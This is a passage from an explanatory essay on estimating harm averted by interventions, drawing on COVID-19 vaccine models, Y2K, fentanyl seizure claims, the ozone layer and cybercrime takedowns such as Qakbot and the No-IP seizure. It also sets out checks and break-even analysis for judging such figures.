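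Both criticisms are reasonable, so estimates from other teams are useful. Benjamin and colleagues cite a regression on reported COVID-19 data that estimated 4.1 million lives saved. CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes another regression, based on deaths from all causes. Both regressions relate actual deaths to actual vaccination, so in principle they include any extra deaths that followed when vaccinated countries reopened. Savinkina's direct estimate of 1.18 million for just 17 countries also makes Ioannidis's 2.5 million for the whole world look low, although Savinkina's range is wide. On this evidence, several million deaths averted in the first year seems more plausible than either 1 million or 20 million.

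The two sides also disagree about how much longer the people saved would live. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that vaccination saved 14.8 million life-years, or about six for each death averted. Benjamin and colleagues estimate 353 million, or about 18 for each death averted. They used the average life expectancy for each age group, which is probably too high for people at risk of dying from COVID-19, because many of them were already ill.

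Even a 24-fold disagreement about life-years may not change the decision. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that developing and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion and returned $60 to $809 for every dollar spent, depending on how they valued health. Their lowest valuation is about $15,000 for a year of healthy life. At that price, 14.8 million years would be worth roughly $230 billion, almost three times the cost. This comparison leaves out the cost of doses given after the first year and the savings from avoiding hospital bills and lost work.

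### Would people have behaved the same way?

The weakest step in Watson's method is the fourth, which removes the vaccine but leaves Rt unchanged. Many governments lifted restrictions in 2021 because people had been vaccinated. The model keeps that reopening in a world without vaccines, so people go back to offices and restaurants while hospitals overflow. Most governments would surely have responded, and many people would have stayed at home without an order.

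In the imaginary city above, people could have halved their contacts instead of getting vaccinated. Each infected person would then have infected one other person, just as with the vaccine, and only 600 people would have caught the disease. Against that counterfactual, the vaccine averted no infections. It spared everyone from giving up half of their contacts, but a count of infections or deaths doesn't include that benefit.

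Watson and colleagues say their estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Rt would have been the same without vaccines, which they made because nobody can predict how governments and people would have reacted. Under this assumption, the estimated benefit is largest where governments vaccinated quickly and then reopened. It is smaller in places such as New Zealand that kept the virus out with strict controls, because the model keeps those controls in place when it removes the vaccine. A reader could wrongly conclude that the vaccines worked less well there.

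In *The impact of COVID-19 vaccination in the US*, Yamana, Galanti and colleagues (2023) tested how much the assumption matters. The team, which included Pfizer employees, modelled 3,142 American counties from 14 December 2020 to 3 June 2021. They fitted the model to reported cases, then removed the vaccine from the model and tried three levels of transmission.

| Transmission without vaccines | Deaths averted | 95% credible interval |
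|---|---|---|
| Same as with vaccines | 123,200 | −74,300 to 403,000 |
| 10% higher | 260,100 | 23,000 to 489,700 |
| 10% lower | −25,100 | −134,800 to 278,800 |

The paper's discussion gives 118,000 instead of 123,200 for the first row, without explaining why. A 10% change in transmission has a much larger effect, moving the estimate by more than 130,000 deaths in either direction. The negative number in the last row means that slightly more caution from December onwards would have saved more lives by June than the vaccines did, because most Americans weren't vaccinated until spring. By May, the simulated country without vaccines had more new cases a day than the real one, even with the extra caution.

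A 10% change has such a large effect because it compounds with each round of infection. After 20 rounds, which takes a few months, an outbreak that grows by 10% a round is 6.7 times as large, and one that shrinks by 10% a round is at 12% of its original size. In practice, the growth slows as people become immune.

He, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign*, found their results much less sensitive to reduced transmission in the world without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines averted up to 1.82 million deaths in 12 countries by mid-November 2021, including 686,000 in the United States, and concluded that this was generally only a slight overestimate unless transmission fell by more than 25%. However, they reduced transmission only from mid-April 2021, and their study includes the large Delta waves later that year, whereas Yamana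 and colleagues stopped before Delta. With a more contagious virus and a longer period, a little extra caution may not have been enough to prevent a large wave. He and colleagues also plotted no scenarios between a 20% and a 50% reduction, so readers can't see how quickly the estimate falls in that range.

Gozzi and colleagues simulated six parts of Italy separately, and used Google's data on people's movements to estimate how often people met. They estimated that vaccines averted 29,350 deaths between 27 December 2020 and 5 July 2021, with an interquartile range of 16,454 to 42,826. That range leaves out half of the simulations, a quarter below it and a quarter above, so it is narrower than a 95% interval from the same simulations would be.

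All of those simulations assume that Italy would have eased its restrictions in late April 2021, as it did in reality. The model then produces a wave of deaths higher than the peaks of January and March. The researchers considered it likely that the government would have stepped in, so they ran another version in which restrictions as strict as those of autumn 2020 returned, and vaccines averted just over 12,000 deaths. This is less than half of the main estimate and lies outside its interquartile range, which does not include uncertainty about how the government would have responded.

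A study that covers more countries can also report a narrower interval relative to its central estimate. Yamana's interval for one country runs from a negative number to more than three times the central estimate, while Watson's interval for 185 countries, when based on excess deaths, is within about 4% of the central estimate. This is probably partly because Watson and colleagues fitted each country separately, so random errors largely cancel out in the total. Errors that shift every country's estimate in the same direction, such as a wrong assumption about behaviour, don't cancel out, and the interval doesn't account for them.

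Benjamin and colleagues argue that they underestimate the value of vaccines by assuming unchanged restrictions. A vaccinated country can choose between fewer deaths and more freedom, and their study doesn't count the benefit of more freedom. This is a fair point about the total value of vaccination, but the study probably overestimates the number of deaths averted, because its model keeps restrictions at the level countries actually had, including after they reopened.

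A better report of such an estimate states the condition along with the number, as in "vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths compared with a world that had reopened in the same way without them." He and colleagues come close when they write that vaccination averted over 1.5 million deaths, or at least made stricter measures unnecessary. Adding a second estimate that assumes a strong government response, as the Italian team did, is better still.

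### Fifty years of routine immunization

*Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock et al., 2024) estimates that, from June 1974 to May 2024, vaccination programmes against 14 diseases averted 154 million deaths, 146 million of them in children under five. Measles vaccines account for 93.7 million of the total, or 61%, and tetanus vaccines for 27.9 million.

The people saved gained an average of 58 years of life each, ten times Ioannidis's figure for COVID-19 vaccines, because most of them were small children. The programmes also prevented a lot of disability. About 8% of the healthy years gained came from averting polio cases, and most of that benefit would not show up in a count of deaths.

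Assumptions about behaviour are probably less of a problem for most of these diseases, since governments didn't impose long national lockdowns to stop measles. But the baseline covers fifty years, and between 1974 and 2024 children generally became better fed and gained better access to hospitals, so fewer of those who caught measles would have died. An analyst who kept the 1974 fatality rate throughout would credit vaccines with lives that better food and medicine would have saved anyway. She also has to consider that a child who survived measles in a very poor country may have died of something else soon afterwards.

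Another large study, *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* (Toor et al., 2021), estimated 97 million lives saved between 2000 and 2030 (95% interval 80 to 120 million). Both studies work out at roughly 3 million lives a year. The agreement is only approximate, because the studies cover different sets of diseases and countries, and part of the second estimate was a forecast that assumed COVID-19 had never disrupted vaccination.

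### What botnet analysts don't have

Researchers who model vaccines can take the effectiveness, e, from randomized trials. Yamana and colleagues, for example, based their 90% effectiveness against infection on trials of the vaccines used in the United States, so they didn't have to estimate it from the national case counts they used for the baseline. An analyst studying a botnet takedown has to estimate both the baseline and the takedown's effect from the same spam data. If spam falls by 20%, she has to decide how much of the fall the takedown caused.

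Vaccine researchers also have better records of harm, because most countries try to register every death, whatever the cause. Watson and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that 40% of deaths in 2020 went unregistered, but where registration works, researchers can count excess deaths even if doctors misdiagnosed many of them. Cybercrime researchers have no comparable records. Most of Hive's victims never reported the attack, and no government registers all company losses, which analysts would need to calculate excess losses.

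It also helps that scientists know how infections spread. The number of new infections depends on how many people are infectious, how many others they meet and how many of those are immune. Researchers can measure each of these roughly, and they can test the model against data they didn't use to build it. Yamana's team had compared their model's estimate of past infections with antibody surveys, which show how many people have had the virus, and found that the two matched well.

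No one has a comparable model of how ransomware affiliates choose a new supplier, or how long a botnet's customers wait before renting another. The closest epidemic equivalent to this displacement is a new variant that partly escapes the vaccine. Watson and colleagues added Delta to their model using laboratory and hospital studies of how it differed from earlier variants. An analyst who expects criminals to adapt to a takedown usually can't study the replacement until it is in use.

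## Testing a claim that harm was prevented

Most readers of an averted-harm figure never see the model behind it, but they can still test the figure with five checks. Some of these need only public data and a little arithmetic. The checks can miss errors, but a figure that fails is probably wrong or unsupported.

### The ceiling check: fentanyl seizures

The harm prevented can't exceed the total harm that could have occurred. On 29 April 2025, U.S. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the government had seized over 22 million pills containing fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, in President Trump's first 100 days, "saving over 119 Million lives". The next day she told the cabinet that fentanyl seizures had saved 258 million lives, or three-quarters of the U.S. population.

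About 87,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in fiscal year 2024, around 55,000 of them from synthetic opioids, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Bondi Far Overstates the Impact of Fentanyl Seizures on American Lives* (2025). At that rate, synthetic opioids kill about 15,000 people in 100 days. Bondi's higher figure is 17,000 times as large.

These people died despite the seizures, so their deaths belong to H1, and H0 could be much higher. A proper ceiling therefore has to come from the number of people at risk. About 0.2% of the population, or roughly 700,000 people, reported using illegally made fentanyl in 2023. Surveys probably miss many users, and some people take fentanyl without knowing it because dealers mix it into other drugs. But even the number of people who used any illicit drug, in most cases marijuana, was about 86 million, or 25% of the population, which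 is below both of Bondi's figures.

The Justice Department was counting doses. It told the Annenberg fact-checkers that it had multiplied the weight of the seized fentanyl by its purity and divided by two milligrams, an amount that can kill an adult:

3,400 kg × 0.1518 ÷ 0.000002 kg = 258,060,000 doses

Earlier attorneys general had used similar counts. Merrick Garland said in January 2023 that the 379 million potentially deadly doses seized could have killed every American. Bondi went further by treating each dose as a life saved.

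The department's estimate of the lives saved by fentanyl seizures wrongly assumes that every dose would have reached a different person and killed them. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug policy researcher, told PolitiFact that people usually survive taking a pill, and that suppliers partly replace the drugs they lose. PolitiFact's *Trump-era fentanyl seizures have not saved up to 258 million lives* (2025) also objects that the calculation treats the seized fentanyl as pure, but the department's formula does adjust for purity.

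The check also casts doubt on less extreme claims. According to PolitiFact, Trump said in October 2025 that each boat the U.S. military destroyed off Venezuela saved 25,000 American lives. If that were true, destroying four boats in a year would save 100,000 people, and overdose deaths without the strikes would have been more than double their 2024 level.

If Bondi had claimed that 5,000 lives were saved, her figure would have passed the ceiling check but still lacked support. Alene Kennedy-Hendricks, a health policy researcher, said she knew of no method for using seizure data to estimate deaths averted.

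### The comparison check: the Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits. Engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail, perhaps shutting down power grids and banks. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on this problem, known as Y2K. Very little went wrong, and the people who had led the repairs credited their work for that.

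The comparison check looks at what happened in places where people did much less. In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2005) points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy for five weeks around the New Year. But Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion on preparations. Small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared also had few problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that organizations should have repaired their critical systems and fixed the others only if they failed.

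Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that did little were less dependent on computers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) makes this argument about developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, used it against the research company IDC's estimate that the world had overspent by $70 billion. According to Barton in the New Zealand Herald, Logan objected that IDC had looked at countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam. The objection is reasonable for those countries, but Quiggin calls the argument absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread.

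A better reply is that Italy benefited from repairs that others had made or paid for. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) describes what Y2K managers told each other at a conference in January 2000. When Italy's coordinator began contacting the main utilities, they told him "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with them for some time without telling the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids and pipelines, so a fix by one of them could help customers in many countries. Late starters also learned from early ones which devices they could ignore. The cost of repairing business software fell from $1–2 a line in 1996 to a few pennies, according to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017).

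Quiggin has two answers. The first is that Italy couldn't have relied on work done elsewhere if safety had depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, as advocates of the repairs claimed. This is a fair criticism of what the advocates said, though they may have been wrong about how much checking was necessary. Umpleby reports that fewer embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) were vulnerable than people had feared. Quiggin's second answer is that if Italy could rely on work done elsewhere, Australia should have waited as well. That may be good advice for a single country, but it wouldn't work if every country followed it, because there would be no repairs to copy.

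Italy also spent more on Y2K than its reputation suggests. According to IDC data quoted by Thomas, Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Comparing the United States with Italy can therefore suggest that the additional American spending achieved little, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had made repairs.

Some Y2K repairs clearly averted harm. When a Swedish utility set the clocks in a nuclear reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000 as a test, the computers shut the reactor down. Waiting to fix systems until they fail works only if somebody notices the failures. A laboratory program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The error came to light only after a health visitor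 in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. These cases justify careful work on important systems, but not checks on minor equipment such as office microwaves.

Such a comparison can be misleading if the intervention also helped the comparison group. A botnet takedown led by German police protects infected computers in Brazil too. An analyst who compared the two countries and found that harm fell equally in both might wrongly conclude that the takedown had achieved nothing.

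### The mechanism check: the ozone layer

Some estimates of what would have happened without an intervention are credible because they follow from a process that scientists have tested. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries largely stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

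In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which governments never regulated ozone-depleting gases and production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

A reader applies the mechanism check by splitting the baseline into steps and asking how well each one has been tested. The chemistry is very well tested, and both laboratory measurements and observations of the atmosphere support it. In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays level until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years. The drop results from a type of reaction that scientists already observe in the Antarctic ozone hole, which makes it more plausible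 than it sounds.

The 3% growth rate is much less certain, because chemistry can't be used to predict how much industry would have produced. Between 2020 and 2065, annual production would grow 3.8-fold at 3% a year but only 1.6-fold at 1%. People might also have cut production without a treaty once they saw the damage. Vaccine models have a similar problem when they keep behaviour fixed as deaths rise. The estimate for 2020 is therefore more reliable than the one for 2065, which assumes the same growth rate for another 45 years.

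Forecasts of ransomware payments are weaker than either, because they rest almost entirely on assumptions about what criminals would have done.

### The placebo check

An analyst with enough freedom to adjust her model can find an effect almost anywhere. A placebo check applies the same method to dates or places where nobody intervened, so any effect it finds there is false.

Suppose an analyst reports that a takedown averted 900 attacks in the following month. She compared that month with three baselines (the previous month, the average of the previous three months and the monthly average of the previous year) and reported the largest drop. A colleague repeats this procedure for 40 earlier months in which police did nothing, and finds a drop of at least 900 attacks in 14 of them. Since the procedure produces such a result 35% of the time without a takedown, the analyst's figure is poor evidence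 that this takedown worked. It would be much stronger evidence if only one of the 40 months had shown such a drop.

The colleague has to choose the best of three baselines, as the analyst does. If he used only the yearly average, he would probably find fewer false savings and make her method look more reliable than it is.

Placebo dates should also resemble the real one. Christmas 2021, for example, resembled the date of the December 2022 police action against DDoS-for-hire sites. An analyst can also apply the same method to a crime that the takedown couldn't have affected. If the seizure of a spam botnet seems to have reduced bicycle theft by 20%, the method is probably flawed.

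### The prediction check

An analyst who already knows the outcome can adjust her baseline to fit it, perhaps without realizing it. The prediction check establishes whether she recorded the baseline before the action.

Suppose a week before a takedown, an analyst predicts 1,000 attacks a month for the next six months if police do nothing, with a range of 850 to 1,150. Attacks then average 900 a month over those six months. Her central forecast implies that the takedown averted 600 attacks, but 900 is within her range, so the takedown may have averted none. If she hadn't recorded a forecast, she could have argued afterwards that a new software flaw would have raised attacks to 1,400 a month, and claimed that the takedown averted 3,000.

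Police can't publish a forecast that would reveal an upcoming operation, but they could give it to an auditor. For ransomware payments, the auditor should also keep a copy of the data, because later revisions to it can change the result. An unexpected event, such as a war, can still make a recorded forecast wrong. The analyst can then publish a revised estimate next to the original and explain the difference.

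The FBI's claim about the 2024 LockBit takedown can't be tested this way because it gives no number or period. Within days of the operation, the bureau told the security company Duo that it had "prevented countless new victims". An analyst at Chainalysis told Duo that her company could study LockBit as it had studied Hive. If Chainalysis had published a forecast of ransom payments that week, outsiders could have compared it with the actual payments.

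Some forecasters published their predictions before 2000. Quiggin published an article, "Y2K bug may never bite", in September 1999. On 11 December, the computer scientist Ross Anderson published *The Millennium Bug* (1999), based on an examination of systems at Cambridge University. He complained that few experts were willing to predict what would happen and that many organizations refused to share what they had found.

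The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin argues that, on the consultants' own figures, the best forecast for such failures in 2000 was also zero.

A correct forecast is evidence for one explanation over another only if the two explanations predicted different outcomes. Sceptics like Quiggin expected little trouble in Australia, and so did officials who trusted the Y2K repairs. They disagreed more about Italy, where the sceptics were right. But Umpleby reports that by November 1999 multinational companies had told U.S. officials that local utilities abroad were in good shape, so people who knew about the repairs also had reason to expect a quiet New Year in Italy. The outcome discredits the warnings about Italy, but it doesn't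 show that the repairs were unnecessary.

### Who produces the figure

The people best placed to estimate averted harm often benefit from a high estimate. Police can use it to defend their budgets, and security companies to sell their services. Politicians can use the same kind of figure for opposite purposes. In April 2025, the Department of Homeland Security announced, in a press release praising Trump's border policy, that border officers had seized enough fentanyl under President Biden to kill 14 billion people. PolitiFact points out that, by Bondi's reasoning, Biden had saved 14 billion lives.

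Thomas led Deloitte's international Y2K consulting, so he has an interest in defending the repairs. But he accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, partly to sell more. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had no clock, which forced customers to replace it.

Quiggin puts more weight on incentives inside organizations. Managers who proposed waiting for failures before making repairs would get little credit if nothing broke and a lot of blame if something did, while those who repaired everything were safe because they could present a quiet January as proof of success. Afterwards, few people had a reason to ask whether the money was well spent. Australia's official report on its programme ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Quiggin recommends officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus.

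Critics have interests too. Quiggin, for example, had publicly predicted that Y2K would be a minor problem, so he had a reputation to protect. Twenty-five years after the event, he remarked in his article *Y2K* that hardly anybody had changed their mind.

A figure can be right even if its publisher has an interest in the result, but that interest is a good reason to ask for the method and data. The Justice Department's claim of 258 million lives saved is absurd, and anyone can see why because the department disclosed its formula. The FBI's figure of $130 million for Hive is far more plausible, but it is harder to check because the FBI didn't explain it.

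### Grading an operation instead

Some researchers grade operations instead of estimating the total harm averted. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, by Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, proposes four dimensions, which are roughly how badly an operation hurts the criminals (severity), how widely its effects spread (scope), how long they last and whether the criminals can undo them (longevity and reversibility), and what message it sends (signalling value). The report, published by the research group Virtual Routes and the British defence think tank RUSI, applies them to operations against REvil, Emotet, Hive and LockBit.

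The framework also separates effects on the targeted group from effects on ransomware as a whole. LockBit never recovered from the police actions of 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity never dies, it multiplies* (2026). Yet ransomware groups claimed 4,737 attacks in 2025, a record in data from the security companies Symantec and Carbon Black. (Their counts are lower than the U.S. intelligence figures given earlier, so the two series shouldn't be mixed.) An analyst could reasonably grade the operation high for its effect on LockBit and low for its effect on ransomware as a whole. Even the low grade would be uncertain, because attacks might have risen further without the operation.

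interface's *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, from a European think tank, also uses categories, including an operation's goal, its likely success and whether its effects are reversible. Officials could assign some of these labels before an operation, which would make it harder to redefine success afterwards.

RUSI's *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* (2026) proposes a narrower framework called MARBLE, short for Measuring Awareness, Recognition and Brand Loss Effects. Its author, Callum Harvey, argues that a ransomware group depends on its reputation, because victims pay only if they expect to get their data back, and affiliates join only if they trust the leaders. He suggests looking for damage in three phases:

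| Phase | What analysts look for |
|---|---|
| Immediate shock | Less activity in the group's chats, or a change in what members discuss |
| Damage within the group | Members blaming each other or moving to other chats, and coverage in the trade press |
| Loss of credibility outside it | Other criminals avoiding the group, and victims paying less |

Analysts can start collecting this evidence straight away, without estimating what the group would have earned. But a damaged reputation is only indirect evidence that harm fell. If LockBit's affiliates lose faith in its leaders and move to Akira, that would count as a success under MARBLE even if the affiliates attack as many companies as before. Harvey also warns that data on ransom payments are imperfect because they often depend on victims' reports.

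Grading an operation doesn't entirely remove the need for a counterfactual. If a gang stays shut down for a year after a takedown, an analyst might give the operation a high grade for longevity, but she still has to ask how long the gang would have lasted without the takedown.

The biggest drawback of grades is that they can't be added up or compared with costs. Suppose one operation permanently closes a gang that takes $2 million a year in ransoms, and another halves the income of a gang that takes $100 million. The first might get higher grades for severity and longevity, but the second averts 25 times as much in ransoms in the first year, assuming no displacement. An official who can afford only one of them needs at least a rough estimate in dollars.

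## Comparing averted harm with the cost of acting

An operation that averts $20 million of harm is worth carrying out if it costs $2 million, but not if it costs $50 million. Police rarely publish what an operation cost, so anyone making the comparison usually has to estimate the cost as well as the harm averted.

### What belongs on the cost side

The biggest cost is often people's time. The U.S. Department of Justice credits the Qakbot operation to authorities in seven countries, two FBI field offices, two European Union agencies and five named American prosecutors. The people involved would have earned their salaries anyway, but they could have worked on other cases, so the value of that other work is a cost of the operation.

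An analyst who looks only at the FBI's spending will also miss the work of private partners, which doesn't appear in any police budget. The security company Zscaler gave technical help, and Microsoft, Shadowserver and others helped notify victims.

The cost of clean-up is harder to assign. The FBI's uninstaller removed Qakbot but left any other malware in place, so the owners still had work to do. Most would have had to clean their machines eventually, so only the extra work caused by the operation counts as a cost. Some costs recur every year, such as securing the new domains that Avalanche's malware generated.

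The last item is collateral damage, which can harm even other defenders. Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues found in *Beheading Hydras* that a Microsoft operation against the Zeus botnet in March 2012 interfered with a sinkhole that someone else was already running.

An analyst should subtract collateral cost only once. The formula for net harm averted already subtracts it, so she should compare the net figure with the remaining costs, or the gross figure (less displacement) with all costs, including collateral cost.

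### The No-IP seizure

On 30 June 2014, Microsoft took control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP, a Nevada company that gives permanent names, called hostnames, to computers whose internet addresses keep changing. Customers use these hostnames to reach home security cameras, game servers and office computers remotely. Criminals used them to communicate with computers infected by two malicious programs, Bladabindi and Jenxcus.

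Boscovich (2014) defended the seizure in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, reporting that Microsoft had detected the two programs more than 7.4 million times in a year and that the criminals chose No-IP 93% of the time when they used a service of this type. A federal judge granted the seizure without hearing from No-IP. No-IP's chief executive found out at 7 a.m. on the day of the seizure, when someone brought the court order to his family home, according to Krebs on Security (2014).

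Microsoft had promised to block the criminals' hostnames and pass all other traffic on to No-IP. Instead, millions of legitimate hostnames stopped working. The two companies described what happened very differently:

| | Microsoft | No-IP |
|---|---|---|
| Hostnames used by criminals | More than 18,400 | Just over 2,000 still active |
| Customers affected | "A number of" them | 1.8 million, with nearly 5 million hostnames |
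| Cause | "A technical error" | Badly configured servers that couldn't handle billions of requests a day |
| End of the outage | Claimed a fix by 6 a.m. on 1 July | Within 24 hours of getting the domains back on 2 and 3 July |
| Result | At least 4.7 million infected computers freed | Months of delay, because Microsoft didn't report the abuse |

Most of No-IP's account comes from its *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). The number of freed computers comes from Finkle's *Microsoft Says Cybercrime Bust Frees 4.7 Million Infected PC’s* (2014), which also reports that Microsoft identified at least another 4.7 million infected machines, many probably still under criminal control.

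Nobody has published a total for the customers' losses, and the individual cases are hard to price. A student told No-IP (2014) that his newly released phone app stopped working and got bad reviews, and that he had nearly failed a class that would have cost $2,000 to repeat. Another customer lost access to the cameras he used to check on his ageing father.

If the outage cost each of the 1.8 million customers an average of $1 a day for three days, the collateral cost would be roughly $5.4 million. To offset that, Microsoft would have had to avert about $1.15 of harm for each of the 4.7 million computers. This would take about a week at 16 cents per machine per day, the rough figure for Avalanche. If the outage instead cost each customer $10 a day, it would take more than two months.

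So the seizure may have been better than doing nothing, despite the collateral harm. But Microsoft could also have asked No-IP for help, and No-IP says that an email or phone call would have been enough to get the hostnames removed. In the settlement nine days after the seizure, Microsoft accepted that No-IP hadn't knowingly helped the criminals and had acted immediately once it saw the evidence. If No-IP would have acted as quickly on an email in June, the seizure caused the outage while averting little more harm than the email would have.

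Microsoft had argued in court that the criminals would move to another service if warned. EFF, a digital rights group, replied that this was a reason to keep the case secret from the criminals but not from No-IP. EFF also calculated that the seizure was "99.6% overbroad", because it targeted about 18,000 hostnames and cut off 5 million. No-IP counted 2,000 hostnames that criminals were still using, so the seizure cut off about 2,500 hostnames for each of those.

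The risk was already known. Dark Reading reported that David Dittrich, a security engineer, had told network operators in October 2013 to try cooperation and reporting before striking back. Dark Reading's *Senate Hearing Calls For Changes To Cybercrime Law* reports that the danger to innocent third parties also came up at a U.S. Senate hearing two weeks after the seizure, where Boscovich spoke.

Planners can estimate some of the collateral cost before they act. Nadji and colleagues start with the domains that investigators already know about and add every other domain that recently pointed to the same servers. They then count the lookups, or requests for a domain's address, on a typical day:

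maximum extra disruption = lookups for the longer list − lookups for the shorter list

This is a maximum because it treats every added domain as legitimate. For Zeus, taking every linked domain would have affected up to 7.5 million more lookups a day than taking only those in the court order. Limiting the additions to domains with a bad reputation would have cut that to 1.6 million. The researchers estimated with a rough test that about 3% of the domains on the longest list were likely to be malicious.

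A count of lookups isn't a count of people, because one computer can make many lookups in a day. The method also can't predict a technical failure like Microsoft's, though testing the replacement servers at No-IP's normal volume of traffic might have revealed the problem in advance.

### Was the Qakbot operation worth it?

Qakbot makes a good worked example because its $58 million in recorded ransoms gives a baseline of about $3.2 million a month. The ransoms averted by the takedown are then:

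averted ransoms = $3.2 million × months of interruption × (1 − share displaced)

Qakbot returned after about three and a half months. The Justice Department also alleges that its leader and his associates turned to "spam bomb" attacks, which tricked employees at victim companies. If half the activity moved elsewhere, the takedown averted $3.2 million a month × 3.5 months × 0.5, or about $5.6 million in harm.

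Under more favourable assumptions, the new version of Qakbot achieved little, so the interruption effectively lasted twelve months, and none of the activity moved elsewhere. The takedown would then have averted about $39 million. The true total could be higher or lower than both estimates. For example, if the interruption lasted three and a half months and 90% of the activity moved elsewhere, the total would be only $1.1 million.

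These sums leave out what victims spend on recovery, including victims who refuse to pay. Security Affairs quotes an analysis by the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic of Black Basta, a ransomware group that was one of Qakbot's customers. The group had attacked more than 329 organizations, and more than 90 of them had paid. If the same share of victims paid across all Qakbot-related attacks, and the $58 million came from 40 of them, there were about 146 victims in total, or eight a month.

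The table assumes that recovery costs each victim $1 million on average. This number is only for illustration.

| What the estimate includes | Per month | 3.5 months, half displaced | 12 months, none displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms only | $3.2 million | $5.6 million | $39 million |
| Plus recovery for victims who paid | $5.4 million | $9.5 million | $65 million |
| Plus recovery for victims who didn't pay | $11.3 million | $20 million | $136 million |

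Including every victim's recovery makes both estimates about three and a half times as large. The bottom row is the least certain, because some of Black Basta's victims were attacked without Qakbot, and other gangs may have been paid more or less often.

The FBI's assessment fits the middle row better than the bottom row. The Justice Department's *Application and Affidavit for a Seizure Warrant* (2023) puts the losses of the hundreds of victims the bureau had identified in the "tens of millions of dollars". Over 18 months, the middle row comes to $98 million, near the top of that range, while the bottom row comes to $204 million. But the agent needed only enough evidence to seize some cryptocurrency, and so had no reason to collect every victim's repair bills.

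A single large payment matters even more over a few months than over a year. One company in the affidavit paid about $3 million. At the earlier rate, about eight victims would have paid during the three and a half months, so adding or removing one payment of that size could change the true amount averted by half.

### Why seized money is not averted harm

The $8.6 million that the FBI seized does not count as averted harm. The victims of those past crimes lost their money whether or not the FBI later acted, so the loss is in both H0 and H1 and cancels when the analyst subtracts H1 from H0. Adding the seized money would wrongly raise the lowest estimate in the table from $5.6 million to $14.2 million.

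An analyst can report any money returned to victims on a separate line, but its return isn't automatic. The Justice Department tells victims that they "may have a legal interest" in the assets and asks them for details of any ransom they paid.

The value of a seizure can also change for reasons unrelated to crime. The FBI seized more than 170 bitcoin, worth about $4.4 million at the affidavit's price of $26,000 each. If the price doubled, the seizure would be worth another $4.4 million, but the operation wouldn't have prevented any more attacks.

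### Break-even analysis

An analyst who can't estimate the harm averted can use break-even analysis to work out how much harm an action would have to avert to cover its cost.

Suppose the Qakbot operation took 50 people a full year at $200,000 each, for a total of $10 million. With half the activity displaced, it would break even after about 6.2 months if the estimate counts only ransoms, 3.7 months if it adds recovery costs for victims who paid, and 1.8 months if it adds recovery costs for all victims. Qakbot reappeared after about 3.5 months. On these assumptions, the operation clearly paid for itself only if victims who refused to pay had large recovery costs, which an official could investigate.

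For a single large loss that may or may not happen, the method uses probabilities. Write C for the cost of the action and L for the size of the loss. An action that lowers the probability of the loss by d averts d × L on average, so it pays for itself if:

d ≥ C / L

To justify its cost, a $2 million operation that might prevent a $500 million attack on a hospital network has to lower the probability of that attack by at least 0.4 percentage points, or 1 in 250. Judging whether a reduction that large is plausible may be easier than estimating the reduction itself.

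Circular A-4 (2003), the U.S. Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on assessing regulations, recommends this approach when important benefits can't be quantified. It suits security rules because an agency can estimate what a passport check costs but has little idea how many attacks the check will stop.

Willis and LaTourrette (2008) applied it to a rule that tightened document checks at U.S. land borders. They used an insurance industry model to estimate the country's expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. The rule would have to reduce those losses by 7% to 13% to cover its cost. If the true risk were half as large, the required reduction would double to 14% to 26%.

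Mueller and Stewart used break-even analysis to criticize American counter-terrorism spending in their book *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011). They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed that a successful attack like the one attempted with a car bomb in Times Square in 2010 would do $100 million of damage, and that the extra spending reduced the risk by 45%. The spending would then avert $45 million in losses, on average, for each attack that would otherwise have succeeded. To break even, it would have to be protecting against 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that would succeed without it.

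The answer depends heavily on the size of the attack. If each attack causes a loss of $200 billion, roughly the scale of 11 September, the same calculation requires averting less than one attack a year.

### The trouble with very large losses

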